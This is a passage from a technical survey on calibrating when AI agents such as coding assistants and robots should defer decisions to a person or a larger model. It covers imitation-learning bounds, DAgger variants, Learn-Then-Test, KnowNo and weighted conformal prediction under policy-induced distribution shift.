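The bounds carry over to deferral if one treats the coding assistant and its user as a single policy. Suppose the log comes from this user working alone while the assistant silently makes proposals, and call a proposal wrong if it differs from what the user did. After deployment, the user's action goes ahead whenever the rule defers, and a right proposal is the same as the user's action. The combined system therefore leaves the user's path only when the rule accepts a wrong proposal. Its ε is

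ε = (share of proposals that are wrong) × (miss rate), measured on the user's states.

If 10% of proposals are wrong and the miss rate is 10%, then ε is 1% and the table above applies. A 50-step session would contain up to 10.9 wrong steps if the rule never caught an error's consequences. Halving the miss rate on the user's states would reduce this to 5.9. Leaving the miss rate at 10% but adding a 10% chance at each step that a deferral brings the session back would reduce it to 3.8. In this example, a modest chance of catching trouble after the first error prevents more wrong steps than halving the number of first errors.

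If r is the chance per step that a deferral returns the assistant to familiar states, an error lasts about 1/r steps, and 1/r replaces T as the effective horizon. Such returns limited the off-track periods to ten steps in the two-state example. But r depends on how often the rule defers in states that follow the assistant's own mistakes. A log of the user's work contains no such states, so the developers can't estimate r from it, even if they can measure ε well.

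A similar argument limits how much the states an agent visits under deferral can differ from those in a log of its solo runs. Ross and colleagues bound the difference between the states a learner visits alone and those it visits when the expert takes each step with probability β. The runs can differ only if the expert steps in at least once, which over T steps has probability 1 − (1 − β)^T. With β = 5% and T = 50, that is 92%. A low deferral rate per step can therefore affect nearly every session, although the bound doesn't measure how much each intervention changes.

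The analogy fails in several places. Imitation theory counts disagreements with the expert, which need not be mistakes. The assistant and the user may write different functions that both work. An assistant with good but unfamiliar habits would almost immediately leave the states the user visits, and ε would be close to 1 although nothing had gone wrong. The quadratic bound would then be useless for predicting harm. But the threshold would still be applied to states it was never fitted on, so the shift can happen without any errors.

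In the proof of the linear bound, the expert finishes the run, but an assistant that defers hands over only one decision and then continues with its earlier mistakes still in its context. An error that would take two steps to recover from if the user took over for good could take many more if the user answers one question and leaves. The theory also assumes that the expert is always available and usually that asking carries no penalty, whereas a deferral rule exists because the user's time is valuable.

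DAgger also retrains a whole policy on the new states, whereas the equivalent for a deferral rule would adjust only one number. Developers would run the assistant with deferral on, have someone label its proposals, and refit the threshold to the pooled data. If low-scoring proposals are usually sound in familiar states but wrong about half the time after an earlier mistake, no single threshold works well in both cases, and the only threshold that allows few errors may be one that defers nearly everything. A no-regret guarantee would compare the developers' sequence of thresholds with the best fixed threshold, which could itself be poor.

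### How DAgger's successors decide when to hand over

Later versions of DAgger add a hand-over rule, since letting a half-trained learner drive a real car is dangerous and labelling every state is expensive. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) proposed SafeDAgger for a simulated racing car. A state is unsafe if the squared difference between the learner's steering angle and the reference driver's exceeds a threshold τ, which the developer sets in advance. A separate classifier predicts from the camera image whether a state is unsafe, without asking the reference driver. If it predicts that the state is unsafe, the reference driver takes over.

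The classifier's first training set contains only states from the reference driver's own laps. In each later round, the car drives with the hand-over rule switched on, and Zhang and Cho add the states that the classifier flagged, then retrain both the learner and the classifier. The rule is therefore fitted partly on states reached while it was in use, unlike a rule calibrated offline. In their simulator, SafeDAgger needed fewer queries than DAgger and drove more laps without a crash.

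But the reference driver labels only flagged states. If the classifier wrongly trusts the learner in some state, that mistake doesn't enter the next training set. The procedure can correct false alarms directly, but it can correct misses only if the classifier flags similar states or the original laps included them. An assistant that learned from its users' answers to its questions would have the same problem, because nobody reviews the edits it makes without asking.

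*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) uses two thresholds. The learner is an ensemble of neural networks, and it may act only if its average action is close to the expert's and the variance between the networks, which the paper calls "doubt", is low. Checking the first condition requires the expert's action, so it can protect the learner during training but can't reduce the expert's work. *CubeDAgger* (2025), which uses this method as its baseline, describes the expert as supplying an action at every step. Only the doubt condition could serve as a deferral rule after deployment.

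Menda and colleagues leave both thresholds for the practitioner to tune. To compare the two conditions on an inverted pendulum, they searched for threshold values that let the learner act in a set share of a grid of angles and speeds, and raised that share each round. The grid gives equal weight to states the pendulum constantly passes through and states it never reaches, so a threshold that lets the learner act in 30% of the grid could let it act at nearly all of the steps in a run, or very few. This was a sensible way to see where each condition allows the learner to act, but it doesn't determine a deferral rate or an error rate.

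Their case for the doubt threshold assumes that the networks will disagree in states near a failure, because experts avoid danger and such states are therefore rare in the expert's data. The rule should then hand over. Any deferral rule would benefit from this assumption, since r would be high exactly when it needs to be. The assumption fails when the networks agree on a wrong action in an unfamiliar state, as in the version of the two-state example where the score barely changed off track.

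*ThriftyDAgger* (2021) uses both novelty and risk to decide when to call the supervisor, and takes account of a budget for interventions. Such a budget makes the choice of calibration states especially important. To call the supervisor on 5% of steps, a developer needs the score that 5% of steps exceed, which depends on whether the expert or the learner took those steps. If they come from the expert's runs, a learner that enters unfamiliar states will exceed the budget. If they come from the learner's recent runs with hand-over switched on, the budget should hold as long as the learner and the threshold stay roughly the same.

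### Tests on language-model agents

Two recent papers adapted DAgger to agents that fix software bugs. Both tested their agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues, where an agent must find the fault in a codebase and write a patch that passes the project's tests.

In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) let a small student model start on a problem, then switched to a stronger expert model at a random turn, drawn uniformly between 0 and 30. The expert received the student's history, rewritten in the expert's format, and worked until the end of the run. In one example, the student spent 29 turns failing to find the bug, and the expert then found and fixed it. Lauffer and colleagues kept only the runs whose patches passed the tests and trained the student on the expert's turns alone.

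Compared with training on runs that the expert handled from the start, this gave relative improvements of 14% for a 7-billion-parameter student and 13% for a 32-billion-parameter one. The two students solved 20.8% and 40.0% of the problems. A published 32-billion-parameter model trained on expert runs solved 36.4% in Lauffer and colleagues' evaluation, but its developers had reported 40.2%, so differences in test set-up can be as large as the gain. Lauffer and colleagues also found that training on the student's own complete runs could make it considerably worse, even after they removed the failures. Training on a better model's actions in the student's states does help, as DAgger would suggest. But they point out that DAgger's no-regret guarantee doesn't apply to their method, because its training states still don't come entirely from the student.

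*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original algorithm. At each turn, a weighted random choice decides whether the teacher or the student acts, and the teacher's share of turns falls during training. The teacher labels every state with the action it would take, even when the student acts. The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model from the same family. Training used 2,338 tasks from SWE-Gym, another collection of real software problems, with 100 held back.

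| Student and training method | SWE-Gym, held-back tasks | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, on-policy distillation | 16.0% | 23.4% |
| 4B, DAgger with turn-level mixing | 17.0% | 27.3% |
| 8B, on-policy distillation | 16.0% | 26.2% |
| 8B, DAgger with turn-level mixing | 19.0% | 29.8% |

On-policy distillation was the strongest of the three baselines, ahead of cloning the teacher's successful runs and reinforcement learning on test results. It also trains the student in states the student reached itself, with the teacher scoring the student's actions. The 3.9-point and 3.6-point gains over it are therefore more likely to come from the teacher's turns, which keep a weak student's early runs from collapsing, and from the different form of supervision than from leaving the expert's states. On the held-back tasks, the gains amount to one and three problems out of 100.

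Li and colleagues also tried a version in which the student acts up to a chosen turn and the teacher finishes, much like Lauffer and colleagues' method. This version beat cloning and reinforcement learning and was competitive with on-policy distillation.

These papers support the claim that language-model agents reach states their expert data doesn't cover. Lauffer and colleagues checked this directly by converting runs into numerical representations, and found that the student's histories moved further from the expert's as a run went on. But both papers test training on the agent's own states, not deferral thresholds. A random draw, not the student's uncertainty, decided when the stronger model took over. The students also had no one to defer to during the benchmarks.

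## Does calibrating on whole episodes, with deferral switched on, solve the problem?

Developers can apply DAgger's lesson by switching deferral on before they choose a threshold. They then run the agent through complete episodes, from the start of a task to success, failure or a step limit, and record what happens. Two systems from 2026 show the difference this makes, because one team fitted its threshold with deferral off and the other with deferral on. In both systems, a small language model hands a step to a larger one when the small model's perplexity is high, meaning it gave a low average log-probability to the tokens of its proposed action.

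### A threshold fitted with deferral off

Piatrashyn and colleagues set their threshold on 100 ALFWorld episodes (2,411 steps) that the small model, Qwen3-80B, played alone, aiming for an average of five large-model calls per episode. They did the same for MiniGrid, a grid world where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. This calibration takes less compute because the large model never runs. They describe the effect of deferral on later scores as "not severe in practice".

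The number of calls still differed noticeably from the target of five per episode. Across the model pairs and scores tested, the agents made about 2.9 to 3.7 calls per episode on ALFWorld and 3.5 to 5.1 on MiniGrid.

The shortfall didn't hurt performance. On ALFWorld, Qwen3-80B alone succeeded in 68.3% of episodes. Perplexity-based deferral raised this to 80.8% with GPT-5.2 as the large model and 79.0% with Qwen3-480B, about the same as those models achieved alone (78.3% and 79.3%). On MiniGrid, success rose from 85.5% to 95.0% with GPT-5.2 and 94.0% with Qwen3-235B. Fewer calls are good if the aim is to save money, but a developer who wanted five human checks per session and got three would have much less supervision than planned.

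Piatrashyn and colleagues also tested a rule that defers at random, with the probability at each step fixed at five divided by the average length of a calibration episode. On ALFWorld, this rule reached 77.0% and 76.0% with the two large models, so most of the improvement came from calling the large model at all rather than from choosing when to call it.

The random rule also helps to explain the missing calls. It ignores the scores, so a change in scores can't affect how often it defers. It makes fewer calls only if episodes get shorter. Episodes get shorter when deferral turns failures, which run to the 50-step limit, into successes. The table compares the actual calls per episode with the number expected if only episode length had changed.

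| Benchmark and large model | Random rule: actual | Random rule: expected | Perplexity rule: actual | Perplexity rule: expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, GPT-5.2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| MiniGrid, Qwen3-235B | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.2 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-480B | 2.9 | 4.4 | 2.9 | 4.2 |

The expected figures are estimates from the published success rates and episode lengths. They assume that the small model did about as well in calibration as in its solo test runs and, for ALFWorld, that successful episodes stayed the same length.

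On MiniGrid, shorter episodes account for nearly all of the random rule's shortfall. The perplexity rule fell short by another 0.5 to 0.7 calls, as one would expect if the large model's actions left the small one in states where it was more confident. But both MiniGrid runs used the same threshold, so sampling error in the 100 calibration episodes could explain part of this extra shortfall.

The ALFWorld figures are harder to interpret, because the random rule also made far fewer calls than episode length predicts. With Qwen3-480B it made 2.85 calls per episode, which at the stated rate of 20.7% per step implies an average of 13.7 steps. But 24% of the episodes failed, and at 50 steps each, those failures account for 12 steps of that average. The successful episodes would have had to finish in just over two steps on average, whereas GPT-5.2 working alone took about 18. Either the random rule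 ran at a different rate or something else differed between calibration and testing. The paper doesn't state whether the 400 test episodes came from the same ALFWorld validation split as the calibration tasks, but easier tasks couldn't produce successes that short. The ALFWorld gap is therefore poor evidence for the size of the shift. The MiniGrid gap is better evidence, because calibration and testing there differed only in the random seed.

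The number of calls also varied widely between episodes. With Qwen3-80B and GPT-5.2 on ALFWorld, the mean was about 3.5 calls per episode and the standard deviation was more than five. Calls were concentrated late in episodes, which Piatrashyn and colleagues attribute to the small model growing less certain as a failing run continues. If the calibration episodes failed as often as the solo test runs, about two thirds of the steps used to set the threshold came from failed episodes.

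They suggest fixing the discrepancy with a warm-up run in which deferral is on and the threshold moves until the number of calls reaches the target. (A later section covers thresholds that keep moving during use.)

### Learn-Then-Test, step by step

*Learn then Test* (2021) provides a way to choose a threshold from complete runs and attach a guarantee to the choice. Suppose the coding assistant's developers want no more than 10% of sessions to end with a broken project. They also accept a 10% chance that calibration will mislead them about this. They could proceed as follows:

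1. They fix a grid of ten candidate thresholds before they collect any calibration data.
2. They run 200 sessions at each threshold, with deferral on, and count the sessions that end with a broken project.
3. For each threshold, they assume that the true failure rate is 10% or more and calculate the highest probability of seeing so few failures. This is the threshold's p-value. It is 9.3% for 14 failures and 0.8% for ten.
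4. They correct for having run ten tests. The simplest correction, called Bonferroni, divides the 10% error allowance by ten, so a threshold passes only if its p-value is at most 1%. That allows ten failures in 200.
5. Among the thresholds that pass, they pick the one that asks the fewest questions.
6. If none passes, they use a fallback chosen in advance, such as asking about every edit.

Without the correction, testing more thresholds makes it more likely that an unsuitable one passes by luck. As *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains, if m unsuitable thresholds each have an independent chance δ of passing, at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − δ)^m. For ten such thresholds and δ = 10%, that is 65%. With the correction, the chance that at least one unsuitable threshold passes is at most 10%, even if the tests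 are correlated. The developers can therefore choose any threshold that passes.

This guarantee is stronger in one respect than the marginal one described earlier, because it limits the chance that this particular calibration sample leads to a bad threshold instead of averaging over good and bad samples.

Calibrating on whole sessions with deferral switched on also addresses policy-induced shift. Each session contributes a single result, so its steps can depend on one another in any way, and that result already includes the effects of every deferral on later states. The developers need only assume that sessions are independent draws from the deployment distribution. In the two-state example, test sessions of realistic length would have revealed most of the rise in selective risk.

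This makes the test conservative. In the example, a threshold is certified at 10% only if it fails in no more than 5% of the test sessions. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) describes a less conservative correction called fixed-sequence testing. The developers order the thresholds in advance, from the one that asks most often to the one that asks least, test each at the full 10% significance level and stop at the first that doesn't pass. A threshold can then pass with up to 14 failures in 200. With an agent, this also means the developers never have to run thresholds looser than the first one that fails the test.

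### Two thresholds tested together

*Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) applies this method to a small model on a local device that can call a larger one in the cloud. The agent has two thresholds. A probe, a small classifier that reads the local model's internal activations, estimates whether the model has settled on an action. The model stops reasoning when the probe's output passes the first threshold. If the perplexity of the resulting action is above the second threshold, the cloud model takes the step.

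The threshold and the reasoning length have to be set together because the length changes the score. On arithmetic problems that the small model got wrong, the perplexity of its answer fell the longer it reasoned, so a threshold that would have caught the error after a short chain of thought missed it after a long one.

For the multi-step tasks, they combine five values of the first threshold with four of the second to form 20 pairs. They run the agent with each pair, with both mechanisms active, and record whether each episode succeeded and what share of its steps went to the cloud. Each pair must pass two tests, which check that its success rate is above a chosen minimum and its average deferral rate is below 70%. To keep the total error allowance at 10% across the 20 pairs, the larger of the two p-values must be at most 0.5%. From the pairs that pass, they choose the one that uses the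 fewest reasoning tokens.

The candidate deferral thresholds came from runs without deferral. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because a badly chosen grid only makes it more likely that no pair passes. Old logs are therefore useful for choosing which thresholds to test, although they aren't enough to establish which ones are safe.

Farzaneh and Simeone give a worked example from MBPP, a set of basic Python problems. The required success rate was 69%, and because there were 45 pairs to test, the p-value had to be at most 0.22%. One pair solved 123 of 154 calibration problems (80%) and passed with a p-value of 0.18%. The small model alone solved 119 (77%) and failed with a p-value of 1.3%. Both success rates were well above 69%, but only the first was far enough above it to allow for luck across 45 tests.

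MBPP can't test the closed loop, however, because each episode ends after the model writes one function, so deferral has no later state to change. A log of both models' answers would have been enough to calculate the result of any threshold. The same is true of their arithmetic benchmark.

The other two benchmarks have several steps. On HotpotQA, the agent has up to seven steps per question. The small model, working alone with full reasoning, scored 21.8% in calibration, just below the required 22%. The jointly calibrated agent met both requirements on average, using 742 reasoning tokens per episode. An agent with calibrated deferral but no early stopping also met them, but used 1,312. In a text simulation of a robot moving between four rooms, with at most six steps and a required success rate of 52%, both agents again met the requirements, and the jointly calibrated one used 64% fewer reasoning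 tokens.

These results show that the procedure can find workable thresholds with deferral on, but they are weaker evidence for the guarantee. Farzaneh and Simeone report averages over 50 random splits of the same 250 questions or 200 robot tasks. The guarantee concerns how often a calibration sample leads to a bad choice, so checking it would require the share of splits in which the chosen pair fell below the minimum. The episodes also last only six or seven steps, which leaves little time for errors to compound.

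The statistical margin is large. On HotpotQA, with 20 pairs and about 188 calibration questions, a pair needs a sample success rate of about 30% to be certified above 22%, and a sample deferral rate below about 58% to be certified below 70%. A developer with stricter requirements would need many more episodes or a much better agent.

When no pair passes, the agent falls back to the small model with full reasoning and no deferral. Farzaneh and Simeone call this a conservative default because it can't exceed the budget for cloud calls. But it may miss the required success rate, as it did on HotpotQA. A coding assistant that could damage files should instead ask about everything, which protects the files but exceeds the budget for questions. If no candidate can meet both requirements, the developers must decide in advance which requirement to give up.

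The unit of averaging also matters. The 70% limit applies to the share of steps deferred in each episode, averaged over episodes, so short and long episodes count equally. Suppose the assistant defers no steps in nine episodes of five steps each, and 40 steps in one episode of 50. The average share is 8%, but the user decides 42% of all steps.

### Calibrating on sequences of correct actions

KnowNo, a 2023 method for robots that take instructions in ordinary language, covers the whole episode without running every candidate threshold with deferral on. Ren, Dixit and colleagues introduced it in *Robots That Ask For Help*. At each step, a language model proposes four actions and assigns a probability to each of them and to a fifth option, which covers anything not listed. The robot keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold. If only one remains, the robot carries out that action.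 Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Ren and colleagues point out that ordinary conformal prediction doesn't apply to the individual steps, because the robot's actions influence what it sees next. They therefore treat a whole task as one calibration case. They score each logged task by the lowest probability that the model gave to the correct option at any step. If the correct options in a three-step task had probabilities of 60%, 35% and 80%, the task's score is 35%.

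The rank argument from the first section then applies to these task scores. It gives a threshold that the lowest probability in a new task has, say, an 85% chance of reaching. If the lowest probability reaches the threshold, so do all the others, and the options the robot keeps include the right one at every step. The robot can apply the same threshold one step at a time without knowing what comes later.

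The calibration sequences come from correct actions rather than the robot's own behaviour, so each context is the one that would arise if every earlier step had been right. The guarantee still holds, although a similar mismatch undermines calibration on a log of human work. As long as the robot's set of options includes the right one, the robot stays on the correct path, because it takes the right option if that is the only one left, and otherwise the person picks it. The calibration limits the chance that the set ever omits the right option. If that happens, the task already counts as a failure, so the robot's later actions don't affect the guarantee.

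Ren and colleagues reason much like Ross and Bagnell, who also compared two runs that are identical until the first wrong action. But Ross and Bagnell started from an error rate per step, while Ren and colleagues bound the chance of any departure in the whole run.

The coding assistant's developers could apply the same idea to the silent log described earlier. For each session, they would record the lowest uncertainty score among its wrong proposals, or infinity if it had none. With 99 sessions and a 10% tolerance, they would set the threshold at the tenth smallest of these scores. A new session would then have at most a 10% chance of containing an accepted wrong proposal, provided the user does the same thing when asked as when working alone and the assistant's context is the same in both cases.

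This guarantee requires more deferrals as episodes get longer. With 10% of proposals wrong and a 10% miss rate, as before, 39.5% of 50-step sessions contain an accepted error if errors are independent. Reducing that to 10% of sessions requires a miss rate of about 2%. With a moderately informative score, the assistant may then have to ask about most of its edits.

Ren and colleagues' robot needed frequent help even on a short task. It had to sort three toy food items by a simulated person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. In 50 trials, its plan was right in 76% and it completed the task in 74%, but it asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. Without help, its plan was right in only 41% of trials. These results are consistent with the theory, but 50 trials are too few to distinguish a success rate of 75% from, say, 68%.

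The proof covers the choice of action but not how it is carried out, and it assumes that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly. In a separate one-step test in an office kitchen, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time, above its target of 85%, but completed the task only 76% of the time. The coding assistant can fail in the same way if it picks the right edit but a tool applies it to the wrong file.

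Several actions may also be acceptable, and each leads to a different later state. Ren and colleagues extend the proof to this case by calibrating on the path that always takes the acceptable option the model ranks highest. The person must follow the same rule, so the researchers show the options in ranked order and ask the person to take the first acceptable one. Someone who chooses the second acceptable option instead could put the robot on a path that the calibration sequences don't represent.

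### When the tested system differs from the deployed one

A certificate from complete runs applies only to the system the developers tested. They have to test again after any change to the model, prompt or tools, even one that makes the agent better on average.

The mix of tasks matters too. Suppose a threshold leads to a broken project in 2% of easy sessions and 30% of hard ones. If 80% of the test sessions are easy, the overall failure rate is 7.6%, within the 10% limit. If users later bring equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, the rate rises to 16%, even though the assistant behaves as before on each kind.

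The helper is also part of the system. When the helper is another model, as in Farzaneh and Simeone's agent, developers can use the same one in calibration and deployment. People are less consistent, but Ren and colleagues' proof assumes that the person always answers correctly. If each answer had an independent 95% chance of being right, the roughly 1.7 questions per trial in the sorting task would reduce the plan success rate from 76% to about 70%. In a 50-step session with the same rate of questions per step, all the answers would be right only 23% of the time.

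Learn-Then-Test doesn't require a perfect helper, because the helper's mistakes show up in the measured results. But the helpers in the test sessions must resemble the ones in deployment. Users who have already approved thirty edits that day may read each edit less carefully than paid reviewers who know they are part of a test.

Treating an episode as the unit also assumes that one episode doesn't affect the next. Benchmarks ensure this by resetting the environment. A coding project isn't reset between sessions, so a bad edit the assistant made on Monday is still there on Tuesday. The policy therefore changes the starting states of later sessions, and the shift that the developers removed within sessions reappears between them. They could avoid this by treating the whole history of a project as one case, but two hundred sessions might then provide only ten or twenty cases.

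### The cost and danger of the test runs

Each candidate threshold needs its own runs, because a session recorded at one threshold doesn't show what would have happened at another once the two lead to different decisions. The earlier example, with ten thresholds and 200 sessions each, requires 2,000 sessions. If each session has 50 steps and the assistant asks about 10% of them, people have to answer 10,000 questions. At a minute each, that takes about 167 hours, not counting the time to check whether the projects still function. Farzaneh and Simeone avoided this work by using a model as the helper and scoring the results automatically.

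Bounding the rate of a rare harm takes many more runs. To certify that no more than one session in a thousand causes serious damage, with a 10% chance of error and a single threshold, the developers would need about 2,300 sessions without such damage. With ten thresholds and a Bonferroni correction, they would need about 4,600 for each threshold.

The runs may also cause the harm that the threshold is meant to prevent, because developers find out that a threshold is too loose by letting the agent act on it. They can reduce the danger by starting with the most cautious threshold and by running the assistant on copies of real projects. But a copy may lack the live database or customer data that make a bad edit harmful, and outcomes measured on it may not match those in deployment. Where test runs are too expensive or dangerous, developers have to use sessions they have already logged to estimate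 how an untried threshold would perform.

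## What can logged data reveal about a policy that has not yet run?

Statisticians call this problem off-policy prediction, because the data come from one policy and the question concerns another. The simplest approach keeps the logged cases but counts some of them more than others. In the first version of the two-state example, 2% of logged steps were off track, compared with 16% in deployment. Each logged off-track step should therefore count about eight times (0.16/0.02), and each on-track step about 0.86 times (0.84/0.98). The selective risk calculated from the log becomes

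(186 × 0.86 + 90 × 8) / (9,310 × 0.86 + 180 × 8) = 9.3%,

which matches deployment, while the unweighted log gave 2.9%. The multipliers are density ratios, meaning how much more likely a case is in deployment than in the log. The correction was easy here only because the 16% was already known. For a policy that nobody has run, developers have to find the ratios some other way.

### Weighting the logged scores

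Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to use density ratios in a conformal threshold. The original rank argument gives the new case an equal chance of taking any place among the n + 1 scores. Under a covariate shift, the chance is proportional to the density ratio instead. If the logged cases have ratios w₁ to wₙ and the new case has ratio w, logged case i gets the share

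pᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ + w),

and the new case gets w divided by the same total. To limit the miss rate, the method puts the new case's share below all the logged scores, which is the worst place for it. The threshold is then the highest logged score for which this share, plus the shares of all lower scores, is at most α. With equal weights and 99 wrong proposals, this is the tenth smallest score, as before.

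Suppose that 90 of the 99 wrong proposals have a ratio of 1, and that the other nine, from off-track states, have a ratio of 8 and include the three lowest scores. For a new proposal with a ratio of 1, the total weight is 163, so a 10% miss rate allows a weight of 16.3 below the threshold. The new proposal and the lowest-scoring logged proposal account for 9 of this. Adding the next logged proposal would bring the sum to 17, which is over the limit, so the threshold falls from the tenth smallest score to the second smallest. If the new proposal's ratio were above 18, it would make up more than a tenth of the total weight, and the assistant would have to ask regardless of the proposal's score.

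The developers can use the same ratios even though this log contains only wrong proposals. If the chance of error for a given state and proposal doesn't change, restricting both the log and deployment to wrong proposals multiplies every ratio by the same constant, which cancels in pᵢ.

Weighting makes the log less informative, because a few cases now determine most of the result. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

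(w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²).

In the example this is 162²/666, so the 99 wrong proposals are worth about 39 equally weighted ones.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They resampled the test cases to favour some wind-tunnel conditions and repeated the experiment with 5,000 random splits. Prediction intervals with a target coverage of 90% covered 82.2% of the shifted cases without weights and 90.8% when weighted by the exact ratios. Coverage varied more from split to split than it did without a shift, as expected with a smaller effective sample.

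They used the exact ratios because they had created the shift themselves. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) stresses that the guarantee requires a true covariate shift and ratios that are known or well approximated. Every kind of case that can occur in deployment must also have had some chance of appearing in the log. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that the deployment distribution must be fixed independently of the calibration cases. This rules out a policy that developers chose by looking at those cases.

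The weighted guarantee is still marginal, so an unlucky log can give a poor threshold. *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2025) develops a version for single-decision problems that aims for coverage given the developer's particular log.

### The ratio for a new policy

Dividing the probability of a case under the new policy by its probability under the old one removes the environment's part, K, and leaves

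w(state, action) = [d_new(state) / d_old(state)] × [π_new(action | state) / π_old(action | state)].

If the developers have both policies, they can calculate the second factor from the probability each policy assigns to the logged action. The first factor is 1 at the first step and much harder to obtain after that.

If an agent's state includes its whole history, only one sequence of actions and results leads to each state. The environment's probabilities cancel at every step, so the occupancy ratio is the product of the action-probability ratios at all earlier steps. A product of many ratios varies widely between sessions, even if each ratio is close to 1.

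Suppose the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability at each step, and the new one chooses the first 60% of the time. The ratio is 1.2 for the first action and 0.8 for the second. Under the old policy, the ratio averages 1 and its square averages 1.04. If steps are independent, the square of the ratios' product over T steps averages 1.04^T, so the developers need about 1.04^T times as many sessions to get the same effective sample. The table shows how many logged sessions would be worth 100 equally weighted ones.

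| Steps in a session | New policy splits 60/40 | New policy splits 70/30 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 148 | 441 |
| 50 | 711 | 167,000 |
| 100 | 5,050 | 279 million |

A modest change of policy is manageable over ten steps, but the larger one is already hopeless at 50.

A shorter description of the state can avoid the unstable product of ratios. In the two-state example, the developers only needed to know whether the agent was "on track" or "off track". Thousands of different histories led to each state, and averaging their ratios gives moderate values of 0.86 and 8. Mittal and Gupta point to reinforcement learning methods that estimate such occupancy ratios directly. But the weights fail if the description omits history that affects the outcome, as they did for a log of scores alone.

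### Reweighting recorded robot movements

Mittal and Gupta also used their robot-arm data to measure how well estimated ratios work under favorable conditions. The 192 movements came from 15 episodes in which the arm picked up, pushed or folded things, and the score was the size of the fixed model's prediction error. For each strength of shift, they drew 500 calibration cases and 10,000 test cases from the pool and repeated this 50 times. Under the strongest shift, the largest movements were about 20 times as likely in the test cases as in the calibration cases.

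To estimate the ratios, they trained a classifier to distinguish test movements from calibration movements without using the outcomes. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and gives a movement a probability h of coming from the test set, the estimated ratio is h/(1 − h). A movement with an 80% chance of being a test case gets a weight of 4. The table gives the coverage of prediction sets with a 90% target.

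| Shift | No weights | Exact ratios | Learned ratios | Learned ratios, capped at 5 | Effective sample, learned ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 500 |
| Mild | 81.6% | 90.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| Moderate | 69.0% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 90.8% | 175 |
| Strong | 55.0% | 91.0% | 90.9% | 83.8% | 73 |

The learned ratios restored coverage almost exactly as well as the true ones. The prediction sets were about 8% wider on average under the strongest shift than under no shift.

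Mittal and Gupta also bound the damage from errors in the ratios. Any set of estimated ratios would be exactly right for some target distribution, and weighted conformal prediction reaches its stated coverage for that one. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Moving from the estimated target to the real one can therefore reduce coverage by at most this distance:

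coverage ≥ 1 − α − TV(real target, estimated target).

The proof requires developers to fit the ratios on data separate from the calibration cases. Under the strongest shift, the distance for the learned ratios was 0.9%, which guarantees coverage of at least 89.1%.

The bound also explains why capping large weights, a common way to stabilise them, can reduce coverage. A cap of 5 raised the effective sample size from 73 to 125 but increased the distance to 18.7%, and coverage fell to 83.8%. The estimate was steadier but was for the wrong distribution, so a developer who checked only the effective sample size would have thought the capped weights were better.

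In practice, nobody knows the real target well enough to calculate the distance. Mittal and Gupta could calculate it because both distributions were defined on the same 192 movements. They also derive a bound from how far the classifier's log loss, a standard measure of prediction error, exceeds the best possible value. Under the strongest shift, the bound guarantees only 66.5% coverage, although actual coverage was 90.9%.

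The shift in this experiment came from resampling instead of running a new policy, so every test movement was available for calibration, and the logarithm of the true ratio was a linear function of the one feature the classifier used. The experiment also concerned single predictions, so it didn't test whether developers can estimate how occupancy changes over a run. It is good evidence that weighting works when the ratios are right, but much weaker evidence that developers can estimate those ratios accurately for a working agent.

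The classifier also needs examples of the states and actions that the new policy will produce. Mittal and Gupta had these examples because they built the test set themselves. The coding assistant's developers would have to collect them by running the new policy for a while. They wouldn't have to label the outcomes, which would save much of the reviewers' time, but the assistant could still damage projects during those runs.

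### Predicting a whole path

Developers who know both policies can instead use the action probabilities directly, without examples from the new policy. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (Taufiq, Ton and colleagues, 2022) does this for a single decision. Given logged contexts, actions and outcomes, the method produces an interval for the outcome of a new policy in a new context. Developers can't tell from the log which action the new policy will take, so the method has to average over actions, which requires a learned model of how actions affect outcomes.

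*Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Kuipers, Tumu and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to several agents moving over several steps. One or more agents switch to a known new policy, while the others keep their policies but react to the switching agents. The aim is a region that contains all the agents' future paths with 95% probability. Kuipers and colleagues include the switching agents' actions in the prediction, so the environment's probabilities and the other agents' policies cancel, leaving a product of action-probability ratios that they can calculate exactly.

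The coding assistant's user is like one of these other agents. A new version of the assistant may ask different questions, but the developers can calculate the ratio without a model of the user if the user still answers a given question in a given state the same way.

The ratio differs between paths, and there are too many possible paths to check. Kuipers and colleagues therefore look for the largest ratio among the paths that belong in the region and apply it to all of them. Using the true maximum could only make the region larger than necessary. But they search for it by sampling from a learned simulator, which may miss the most extreme paths.

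Kuipers and colleagues tested their method on three simulated particles moving around a plane, one of which switched to a policy with an extra tendency to move down. They predicted the next 8 or 12 steps. Without weights, the prediction regions' coverage fell by as much as 20 points. Their weighted method held the 95% target until the extra tendency reached 20%, then fell below it, though by much less than the unweighted regions did. They attribute the remaining shortfall to missed maximum ratios. For the 12-step paths, between 1% and 7% of the regions were unbounded, so they excluded nothing.

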